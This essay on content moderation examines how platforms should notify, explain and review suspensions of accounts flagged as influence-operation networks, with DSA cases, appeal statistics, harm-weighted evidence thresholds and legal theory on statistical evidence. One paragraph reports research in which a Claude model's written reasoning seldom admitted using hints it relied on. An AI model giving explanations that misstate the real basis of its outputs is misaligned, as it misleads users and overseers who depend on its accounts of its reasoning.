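Even people whom the DSA plainly covers often don't get what it entitles them to. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, describes Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May he lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment-lending project because both were linked to his Facebook account, which Meta had already removed. Meta's email gave no specific ground. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that the company was checking his documents, although he had not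 sent any. PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, also lost its page. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for subscriptions that were supposed to include access to human support, reached a person once, and got no help. Meta says it gives reasons as the DSA requires, but it did not answer Ströbele Romero's question about whether a human always reviews an appeal.

Neither case involved an accusation of running an influence operation, and both descriptions come from the people suspended. The cases are still relevant because a genuine user in a flagged network would also be flagged because of a linked account and receive a notice without an explanation.

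On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made a set of Meta's promised improvements binding, with four months to carry them out. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that people appealing will get a text box to explain their case and the option to attach up to three files. Until now they could not send a document to prove that a page was theirs. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission opened its case on 30 April 2024, 31 months before the announcement.

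Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has recorded more than 700 complaints of censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will read the attachments and how much of the work software will do. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Both demands are reasonable, but the deadlines matter more for anyone suspended just before a vote. The Commission has no open case on Meta's complaint routes.

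### Rules that companies adopt voluntarily

The DSA protects people in the EU, so it would not have helped the Tunisian musicians who received a final decision without a reason in 2020. Users in most countries still depend on whatever explanations and appeals companies choose to offer.

The best-known voluntary standard is the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics drew up in 2018 and revised in 2021. They call for companies to publish how many posts and accounts they act against, notify every affected user, and offer a timely appeal to a person who had no part in the first decision. Notices should identify the rule and explain how the company detected the problem. The principles go further than the DSA by calling for companies to tell users when a state was involved in flagging them, which would close the gap for informal tips, and to use reviewers who know the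 language and culture concerned. But nobody can enforce the principles, and they allow a company to withhold notice in some cases, such as spam, if its public rules say so. A company that treats every coordinated network as spam could use that exception to withhold notice from the people who most need it.

Meta's Oversight Board makes decisions that bind the company. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* describes it as a content moderation "supreme court" that Meta created and funds. It chooses a small number of cases and was designed mainly to judge individual posts. Its most famous case was about an account, Donald Trump's, but Facebook, not Trump, referred it to the board. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension and criticised Facebook for making it indefinite without a clear standard. The board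 is a poor route for dozens of little-known people who need an answer within days, and a network takedown may not be based on any post.

### Explaining a network flag

Ana did post the same link as 89 other accounts at about the same time. If the platform tells her only that her account resembles others, she has nothing to dispute. The platform drew the wrong conclusion from that resemblance, so it has to tell her what it concluded.

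A useful explanation would tell her which of the five claims the platform is making about her, and what might answer each one.

| Claim | What the platform should tell Ana | What she could send |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts act alike | The subject, the period and roughly how many accounts | An ordinary reason, such as a newspaper's evening alert |
| They do so by arrangement | Whether it thinks one person ran them or many people agreed to post | The newsletter that asked members to post |
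| They hide who they are | Whether it doubts her name, her photograph or her control of the account | Proof of identity, or someone who can vouch for her |
| Someone operates them from a certain country | The country, and whether it means her account or only others | Evidence of where she lives, or why she uses a VPN |
| A state directs them | Which state, and whether it thinks she knew | Who employs her and who funds the association |

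The platform should also explain which of these claims break its rules. If open campaigning is allowed, Ana can admit that the association arranged the posts and concentrate on proving that she exists. An innocent person who doesn't know it is allowed might deny the arrangement and look like a liar when the newsletter turns up.

Nobody can prove that she has never taken a foreign government's money. A platform that claims a user has done so should therefore have to produce evidence first, as the EU's courts require of governments in sanctions cases.

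Some companies may have a language model write these explanations, but its fluent text might not describe how the system reached its result. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a platform has no reason to assume that its own detector does. If the model flagged Ana because of her surname and then wrote that she posted at seven o'clock, she would spend her appeal disputing the wrong reason.

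Older kinds of classifier have a similar problem. Separate software often estimates which features mattered most, and it can point to posting times when the classifier mainly used reposts, because both patterns appear in the same accounts.

A platform can test an explanation before sending it. For example, an engineer can remove Ana's seven o'clock posts from the data and run the detector again. If it still flags her, those posts were not the whole reason. A better approach is to save the evidence investigators used when they made the decision and write the explanation from that. Tseng and colleagues' investigating agent, which ties each conclusion to a database query, comes much closer to the "actually applied" standard in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling than an explanation written afterwards.

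### A notice that gives away no method

The platform could write to Ana like this.

> We suspended your account in all countries on 1 March. We will not delete anything while you can still complain, and you can download your posts and contacts. Section 6 of our rules bans networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. We believe that one organisation ran about 90 accounts that posted about the planned gas terminal in February, that yours was one of them, and that the name on it is false. We are not accusing you of posting anything false or illegal, and we are not claiming that a government was involved. Our rules allow people to campaign together if they are open about who they are. We began this investigation ourselves. Software picked out the group, then an investigator examined your account separately and decided to suspend it. You can show us that we are wrong by proving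 that you are a real person who runs this account, for example with an identity document, a short video call or a letter from an organisation that knows you. If a group asked you to post, you can send us its message. If you use a pen name for your safety, you can tell us, and we will not publish your real name. We have not given your details to the police, a government or researchers. You can complain free of charge until 1 September, and someone who took no part in this decision will reply with reasons within three days. You can also go to a certified dispute body, or to court at any time.

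An operator who got this notice would already know which accounts he had lost. He would learn the platform's estimate of the network's size and the month it examined, but not whether it had noticed his timing, phone provider or credit card. The notice should use the same broad wording for every account in the network, because an operator with 40 notices can compare them. If an outside organisation supplied the lead, the platform can say so without naming the organisation, since the DSA requires naming a person who submitted a notice only where "strictly necessary".

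The three-day limit is a choice, since the law doesn't require one that short. A platform that takes down 90 accounts can estimate how many people might complain and have reviewers ready. Husovec partly agrees that stronger penalties should come with stronger procedural rights, so that someone who loses an account gets more protection than someone whose post is labelled.

### What the appeal figures show

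Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that EU users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that the platforms overturned nearly 50 million of them, about 30 per cent.

Outside dispute bodies find for users more often. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 7,378 of them (72 per cent), the platform did not supply the material, so the centre found for the user by default. When it could review the material, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. However, many of those disputes were about posts that a platform had refused to remove, which is a different kind of mistake.

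Suspended accounts were the centre's largest category. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but had decided fewer than 150 after a proper review, overturning the platform's decision in 35 per cent of those. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but Ana's platform might have no such post to send, because it suspended her for acting in concert with others. To judge a network case, a dispute body would need access to the other accounts' records, under strict confidentiality, and staff who know how to read them.

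*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of these bodies. At User Rights, in Berlin, 84.4 per cent of concluded cases ended with a finding that the platform's decision was unjustified. That share includes many cases decided on missing information, and it was 72.1 per cent among cases that had a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms, so all of them have an interest in the system growing. They nevertheless report its main weakness, which is that the outcome does not always match the body's recommendation. It did in nearly 90 per cent of cases at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms.

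| Who decided | Decisions reversed | Why the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, after complaints in the EU | About 30% | Covers every kind of moderation, and the platform marks its own work |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all cases with material to review | 59% | Includes harmful posts left up |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts with material to review | 35% | Fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 disputes |
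| User Rights, all concluded cases | 84.4% | Includes findings made because the platform sent nothing |

None of these figures is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts as parts of networks, and 1,000 of them are genuine. The owners of half the genuine accounts appeal, as do the operators of 5 per cent of the other 9,000, which makes 500 and 450 appeals. If reviewers restore 80 per cent of the genuine accounts appealed and 10 per cent of the operators', they reverse 445 of 950 decisions, or 47 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the suspensions were wrong.

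If the notices were so vague that only one genuine owner in twenty complained, reviewers would reverse 85 of 500 decisions, or 17 per cent. The platform would have made the same 1,000 mistakes, but its record would look much better. A low reversal rate is therefore poor evidence of accuracy unless people understood what they could appeal against.

The way platforms cooperate also distorts the figures. If a company mostly sends a dispute body the files it can easily find, or those for cases it expects to win, the results will make the company look better than it is. The 35 per cent figure for suspended accounts could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because people with weak cases have less reason to persist through two rounds of complaint.

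### When the operator appeals

Real operators also appeal, and some of them will lie convincingly. The Federal Agency of News went to court. OpenAI found Chinese operators studying Facebook's reporting systems, and such people have very likely filed appeals too. Language models can write a convincing appeal in the voice of an ordinary user in many languages, and image generators can help forge an identity card.

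In the first version of the example above, reviewers restored 400 accounts to their owners and 45 to operators. That seems a reasonable trade-off for accounts with small audiences, especially as the platform can keep watching restored accounts and could hold back advertising from them for a few months. For an account with a million followers in the last week of a campaign, it would be sensible to ask for stronger proof before restoring it, and to do so within hours.

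Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a time from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. An operator can get round this by sending one complaint from each of his 40 accounts. But 40 complaints from the same device, or from people who all refuse a video call, would be further evidence that one person runs the accounts. Appealing is also more work than posting a link, because the operator has to answer questions as each invented person.

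Stronger proof of identity is a problem for dissidents who post under false names to avoid arrest by their governments. They may not trust a platform with their passports, and Twitter's suspension of China's critics in 2019 shows that detectors do flag them. An organisation that already knows them could vouch for them instead, as Access Now's helpline informally did in a similar way for the Tunisians. A platform could recognise such groups in advance and publish how often the people they vouched for turned out to be fake.

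## How sure should one be before each kind of action?

A platform that can undo most of its mistakes within days can act on weaker evidence than one whose mistakes are permanent. How much weaker depends on the harm each kind of mistake does.

### Weighing two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an influence operation. If the platform suspends the account, it may be silencing a genuine user, and H stands for that harm. If it leaves the account alone, it may be sparing an operator, and M stands for that harm. Suspending has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and leaving the account alone has an expected harm of p × M. Suspending is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

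p > H / (H + M)

| Harm of suspending a genuine user, compared with sparing an operator | Suspend only if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |

If a platform suspends accounts that each have exactly a 95 per cent probability of belonging to an operation, it removes on average 19 operation accounts for every genuine one. If one wrongful suspension is as bad as 19 missed operation accounts, suspending them does as much harm as good. These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either harm.

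The probability has to take account of how rare operations are, so a detector's raw score is not enough. If 15 per cent of a detector's flags are right, suspending an account on a flag alone makes sense only if leaving an operator active is almost six times as bad as silencing a genuine user. Having an investigator look at the account is easy to justify, because it does the user very little harm.

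The probability compared with the threshold must be that of the claim that justifies the action. Investigators might be 97 per cent sure that an account is fake and 30 per cent sure that a state runs it. With a threshold of 95 per cent for both actions, they could suspend the account for being fake but not call it state-run.

### What an appeal is worth

Suppose a permanent wrongful suspension does 19 units of harm and failing to suspend a real state operator does 1. The threshold for suspension is then 19 ÷ 20, or 95 per cent. If the platform reverses 80 per cent of its wrongful suspensions, and those users each suffer 1 unit of harm while waiting, the average harm of a wrongful suspension is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.6. The threshold falls to 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or about 82 per cent.

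The 80 per cent has to be a share of all mistakes, including those that nobody appeals against. In the earlier example of 1,000 wrongly suspended users, half appealed and reviewers restored 80 per cent of those, so the platform corrected only 40 per cent of its mistakes. The average harm is then 11.8 and the threshold 92 per cent. When the notices were so vague that only one user in twenty appealed, the platform corrected 4 per cent of its mistakes, which puts the threshold back at almost 95 per cent. A company therefore can't justify acting on weaker evidence by pointing to an appeal process that few people use.

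Delay also raises the threshold, to 89 per cent if waiting does 5 units of harm instead of 1. Mistakenly restoring operators has a smaller effect. If reviewers restore one operator in ten, suspending an operation account prevents only 0.9 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises from 82 to 84 per cent.

Some actions cannot be undone on appeal. Even if a Romanian court had ruled in January 2025 that the annulment of the presidential election was wrong, the run-off could no longer have taken place on 8 December 2024.

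### When there is a milder option

So far the platform has had only two choices. Suppose it can also stop recommending an account to strangers while letting its followers see what it posts. Say that this does a genuine user 0.5 units of harm, and that an operator restricted in this way still does 0.4 units. The expected harm of each choice is then:

| Probability that the account belongs to an operation | Leave it alone | Stop recommending it | Suspend it, with an appeal |
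|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | **0.15** | 0.49 | 3.91 |
| 60% | 0.60 | **0.44** | 1.84 |
| 85% | 0.85 | **0.42** | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.41 | **0.23** |

Suspension is now the best choice only above 91 per cent. At 85 per cent it is still better than doing nothing but worse than the milder restriction. A platform that justifies a suspension by the harm of doing nothing has therefore not compared it with the milder restriction.

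The milder option works this way only if users know about it. Someone who isn't told that her reach has been reduced cannot appeal, and may lose her audience for a year without finding out why.

### One threshold for the network, another for each member

Suppose investigators identify a network of 1,000 accounts with 95 per cent precision, so 50 of the accounts are genuine. If wrongly suspending a genuine account is 19 times as bad as leaving a state-run account active, the harm of removing all 1,000 equals the benefit, because 50 × 19 and 950 × 1 are both 950.

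Accounts in the same network can differ widely in how likely they are to be fake. Suppose login records link 900 of a network's 1,000 accounts, and 891 of those are fake. The other 100 are included only because they reposted the network's material, and 59 of those are fake. Precision across the whole network is still 95 per cent, but each account in the second group is only 59 per cent likely to be part of the operation. With the appeal described above, removing all 1,000 does 50 × 4.6 = 230 units of harm. Removing only the 900 wrongly suspends nine people and leaves 59 operation accounts running, for a total of about 100 units.

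The platform also needs to be sure that the network is an operation. If it is wrong about this, every suspension is wrong, and together the suspensions can do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes. If one member of the residents' association loses her account, 49 others can still tell the council what they think of the gas terminal, but if all 50 lose theirs, the council may hear from nobody. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for suspending a network than for suspending a single account.

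A strict threshold for individual members spares a few doubtful accounts, but this does little harm once the core of the network is gone. An operator who has lost 39 of his 40 accounts can no longer make one opinion look widely shared.

A genuine network can also include a fake member, as the hosts of the Washington protest did, so evidence against one member is not evidence against the rest.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

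Suppose a platform knows that 950 of the 1,000 accounts in a cluster belong to the consultant. Ana is a genuine member of the residents' association, but the platform knows only that her account is in the cluster. On that evidence, her account is 95 per cent likely to be fake, but many philosophers and lawyers would still say that the platform should not suspend her.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two well-known puzzles of this kind. In one, a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, and only ten bought tickets. John was there, so it is 99 per cent likely that he got in without paying, but most people would think it wrong to convict him on that evidence. In the other, a bus causes harm. Courts will accept an eyewitness who is right 70 per cent of the time and says it was a Blue Bus Company bus, but usually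 not proof that the company owns 70 per cent of the local buses, although the probability is the same.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, offers a causal explanation. If a witness says a taxi looked red, the likely reason is that it was red. The accident did not cause the number of red taxis in town, and that number does not explain why a red taxi in particular would have been in the accident. In her hardest case, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicts the man who fired 95 pellets of murder has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but Thomson argues it would be right only by luck.

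Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. If the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, one possible cause is that the company discriminates. Discrimination would also explain why it turned down a particular applicant, so she counts the figures as evidence about his case.

By her test, a login from the consultant's phone is evidence about Ana's account, because if he ran the account, that would explain the login. The share of fake accounts in Ana's cluster is not evidence about her own account. The time she posts is a less clear case. The consultant's schedule would explain a post at seven o'clock, but so would the newspaper's alert, and an investigator has to find out which one was the cause.

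Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the evidence for it would have been different had the belief been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still own 70 per cent of the buses, so only the testimony supports a sensitive belief. A belief that Ana is fake, based only on her cluster, is not sensitive, because a genuine Ana would be in the same cluster.

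They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to imagine choosing between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only when it knows that someone is guilty and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They themselves would choose the second. They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason. If John knows that a court will judge him by how many other people bought tickets, buying one won't help his case.

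This argument carries over well to platforms. If a platform removes everyone in a mostly fake cluster, Ana gains nothing by using her real name. The consultant could even get the residents' association suspended by having hundreds of fake accounts repost its photographs. Requiring evidence about each account stops that tactic from working. Such evidence is also easier for a platform to get than for a court, because a platform can look up which device Ana uses, while nobody can find out afterwards whether John paid.

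The requirement matters less for mild precautions. Enoch and colleagues suggest that relying on statistics may not be suspect at all in some decisions about allocating resources or preventing harm. An investigator makes this kind of decision when choosing whose login records to check first.

Philosophers disagree about why bare statistics seem inadequate. Ross lists several explanations, including that a belief based on them is "unsafe", meaning it could too easily have been false. Michael Pardo thinks safety is what matters in law, and Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their own account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. For Ana the two theories lead to the same result, because a platform that judges her by her cluster could easily be wrong about her. Courts are not entirely consistent either. In 1980 a Michigan appeal court accepted a claim against the rental company Hertz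 over a yellow truck with its logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

### Suspicion by algorithm

The police face the same question before a search. American law requires suspicion of the particular person, and courts have generally refused to find it in a statistical likelihood alone. In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), Rich, a law professor, considers software trained on government data to pick out people who are probably committing crimes. Before such software, a person had always decided whether the known facts added up to suspicion. Rich concludes that existing doctrine on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US constitution that limits searches, is inadequate for these programs, and he proposes ways outside the courts to make sure they are accurate.

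Simmons (2016) is more hopeful in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, arguing that predictive algorithms could judge suspicion far more accurately than people do, so that the police would stop and search fewer innocent people. His argument depends on keeping improper factors such as race out of both the algorithms and the data.

Simmons has a good point, because rejecting a detector means relying on somebody's hunch, and British officials and an experienced analyst both misjudged Ian Shilling without a detector. But police who search a car boot soon learn whether they were right, while a platform that suspends Ana learns nothing unless she complains. A search is more like an investigator checking a flagged account's login records, which can show that the flag was wrong before anyone loses anything.

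Rich's proposal to check accuracy outside the courts suits platforms even better than it suits the police, because most flags never reach a judge. It doesn't replace reviewing each case.

### Can anyone put a price on the harms?

The formula requires a ratio between two harms that have no common unit, so nobody can say that one is exactly 4.6 times as bad as the other. A suspended resident can no longer take part in a debate, and a deceived voter may have based a choice on a lie.

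In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) accepts much of this objection. She declines to propose a mathematical formula for balancing interests online, and expects content moderation to remain messy and often wrong. But she argues that platforms cannot avoid choosing between kinds of error. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, about 1.1 million a day. Even if it was right 99 per cent of the time, it would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day.

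Douek gives the example of Facebook, which banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering. Its automated systems got in the way of volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements still got through. A stricter system would have blocked more volunteers, and a looser one would have let in more scammers. Douek wants platforms to say which mistakes they prefer, defend their error rates in public, and give people a way to correct mistakes.

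Any threshold for suspending accounts implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful suspension and the harm of missing an operator, even if the platform never states one. The ratio is the threshold divided by what is left over, so a platform that suspends at 80 per cent is treating a wrongful suspension as 80 ÷ 20, or four times, as bad as a missed operator. Tian and Rizoiu's training penalties counted a missed operation account as twice as bad as a wrong flag, which would make it worth flagging any account more than one-third likely to belong to an operation. That threshold may be fine for choosing whom to investigate, but it would be reckless for suspensions. The formula can't settle the right ratio, but it makes the one in use easy to criticise.

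A platform's own ratio may also be a poor guide. The platform bears little of the harm to Ana, and it fears headlines about Russian bots more than a complaint from a residents' association. If there were no such headlines before an election, it might instead be too reluctant to act, to save money on investigators.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) is the most thorough attempt to derive the required strength of evidence from the consequences of acting on it. Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, argues that legal scholars have offered surprisingly little justification for the familiar standards. He suspects that much of the appeal of the 50 per cent rule in civil cases is that it is an obvious number to settle on. He points out that high stakes don't by themselves justify a strict standard, because they often make both kinds of mistake worse. If H and M both triple, the threshold stays the same.

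For punishments, Kaplow looks at how the evidence threshold changes behaviour. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. He would demand very strong evidence where the harm is small, the culprits are hard to deter and many innocent people might be put off. Taking down a little-read network fits these conditions. A ministry that loses 40 accounts can open 40 more, but a residents' association that loses its accounts may give up campaigning, and the association in the next town may do the same.

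He shows that a stricter standard can lead to more wrongful findings. If associations stop fearing suspension, more of them will organise campaigns and come under examination. The platform may then make more mistakes in total, although each association runs a smaller risk and more people are speaking. The number of wrongful suspensions is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a standard works.

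Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug compares how much the drug would help some patients with how much it would harm others, and may approve it even if it works for fewer than half of patients. Taking down a network is mostly a decision of this kind, so comparing H with M fits it fairly well. Sanctions on a commentator are harder to fit, even though the EU calls them preventive, because they may also silence other commentators whom nobody has accused of anything.

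He adds that demanding stronger evidence can make it harder for officials to pursue their political opponents. This is a strong reason to set higher thresholds for governments than for platforms, because ministers are most likely to suspect people who oppose the government.

### Waiting has victims too

Anyone who demands near certainty before acting ahead of an election must account for the voters who are deceived in the meantime. The formula includes this harm, because M grows as the vote approaches. But H grows too, because restoring an account after the vote does little for an owner who wanted to influence the result.

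Suppose that in the last week before an election, sparing an operator does 3 units of harm instead of 1. If the platform takes as long as usual to decide appeals, a suspended user misses the vote, so suppose also that waiting does 10 units of harm instead of 1. The average harm of a wrongful suspension is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 19 = 11.8, and the threshold is 11.8 ÷ 14.8, or 80 per cent, almost the same as the earlier 82 per cent. If the platform decides appeals within hours, so that the average harm stays at 4.6, the threshold falls to 61 per cent. An approaching election therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only if the platform also speeds up its appeals.

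Earlier in a campaign, it is usually better to ask before suspending an account. Suppose an operation's harm is spread evenly over ten weeks and an account is 90 per cent likely to belong to it. Waiting one day for a reply has an expected harm of 0.9 ÷ 70, or about 0.013 units. Suspending at once has an expected harm of 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46 units, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the account is not part of the operation. Asking is better even if the reply settles the matter in only one case in ten.

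The size of the audience matters as well. The Chinese accounts that posted about American data centres in early 2026 had almost no readers. If leaving such an account up does only 0.1 units of harm, the platform should be 98 per cent sure before suspending it. Investigators have plenty of time to examine an account that almost nobody reads.

The pandemic is a useful precedent for accepting more errors in an emergency. Douek describes how platforms relied more on software, admitted that it would make more mistakes, and argued that moderating too little would be worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, usually a critic of automated moderation, gave them credit for being frank and pressed them to make the change temporary. A platform could do the same for an election by announcing the lower threshold and its end date, and later reporting how many suspensions were wrong.

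### Comparing graduated standards

Several published rules and proposals ask for more as the consequences become more serious, but they ask for more of different things.

| Approach | What changes with the stakes | Its main weakness for network flags |
|---|---|---|
| American legal standards | The probability required, from reasonable suspicion to beyond reasonable doubt | They come with no fixed numbers, and do not say which claim about a network needs proof |
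| Proportional liability | The penalty, which matches the probability | An innocent person always pays something |
| Stepwise liability | The penalty, which grows as a case passes each procedural test | A short campaign may be over before the later steps |
| Husovec's view of the EU's rules | The procedural rights | A better hearing does not set the strength of evidence |
| Canada's election directive | The government's response, from informing a candidate to warning the public | It does not say how much confidence is enough |
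| Douek's proportionality | The justification required | It leaves the acceptable error rate to the platform |

Under proportional liability in civil law, a defendant who is 60 per cent likely to have caused an injury pays 60 per cent of the damages. A platform could likewise cut an account's reach by 60 per cent if it is 60 per cent likely to be fake, but this often does more harm than the better of removing the account and leaving it alone. Suppose H and M are both 1 and each changes in proportion to the cut. Removing the account does 0.4 units of expected harm, leaving it alone does 0.6, and the 60 per cent cut does 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A partial restriction is better only if it hinders operators much more than genuine users, as the milder option above did.

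Douek's approach adds a test the others lack. The platform must state its rule and purpose in advance, show that a restriction serves that purpose, and go no further than necessary. Facebook's removal of the Washington event would have failed the last requirement even if Facebook had been certain about the fake Page, because it could have left the event to the other hosts.

Stepwise liability is the easiest for platforms to turn into a routine. A civil claim must pass a series of tests that require more and more evidence on the way to trial. The proposal would attach part of the liability to each stage instead of leaving it all to the end. For a network, a flag would lead only to an investigation. If there were a sign that an account was not what it claimed to be, the platform would stop recommending it and question its owner. The platform would suspend the account if evidence tied it to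 the operation, and could name a state if there were evidence of orders or payments.

Twitter's suspension of Chinese government critics just before the 2019 Tiananmen anniversary is the hardest case for anyone who wants to act quickly. Under the stepwise rule, a spam sweep alone would not have been enough to suspend them, so they could have kept posting through the anniversary. But many dissidents hide who they are, so some would have reached the second step and been sent a question. A lawyer in Beijing might be afraid to answer, or might be in detention. The rule protects her only if silence does not count as evidence. Someone running a state network could then also refuse to answer, and his accounts would stay up, with a smaller audience, until investigators found other evidence.

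The Internet Research Agency's Facebook pages, which reached millions of Americans, are the hardest case for those who want to wait. The stepwise rule works well here, because Facebook could have acted without evidence that the Russian government was involved. It could have stopped recommending the pages as soon as it found that the people running them were not the Americans they claimed to be, and removed each page once it had tied it to the network. But none of this would have begun until somebody flagged the pages, so a standard of proof is not enough unless the platform is also looking for such pages.

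Neither case tests the rule on a network built for a single evening, such as one that spreads a forged recording of a candidate the night before a vote. The polls would open before the platform had questioned the owners. A temporary freeze on the recording would stop its spread without a finding against anyone who had shared it. But if the recording turned out to be genuine, the platform would have hidden real news from voters just before they voted.
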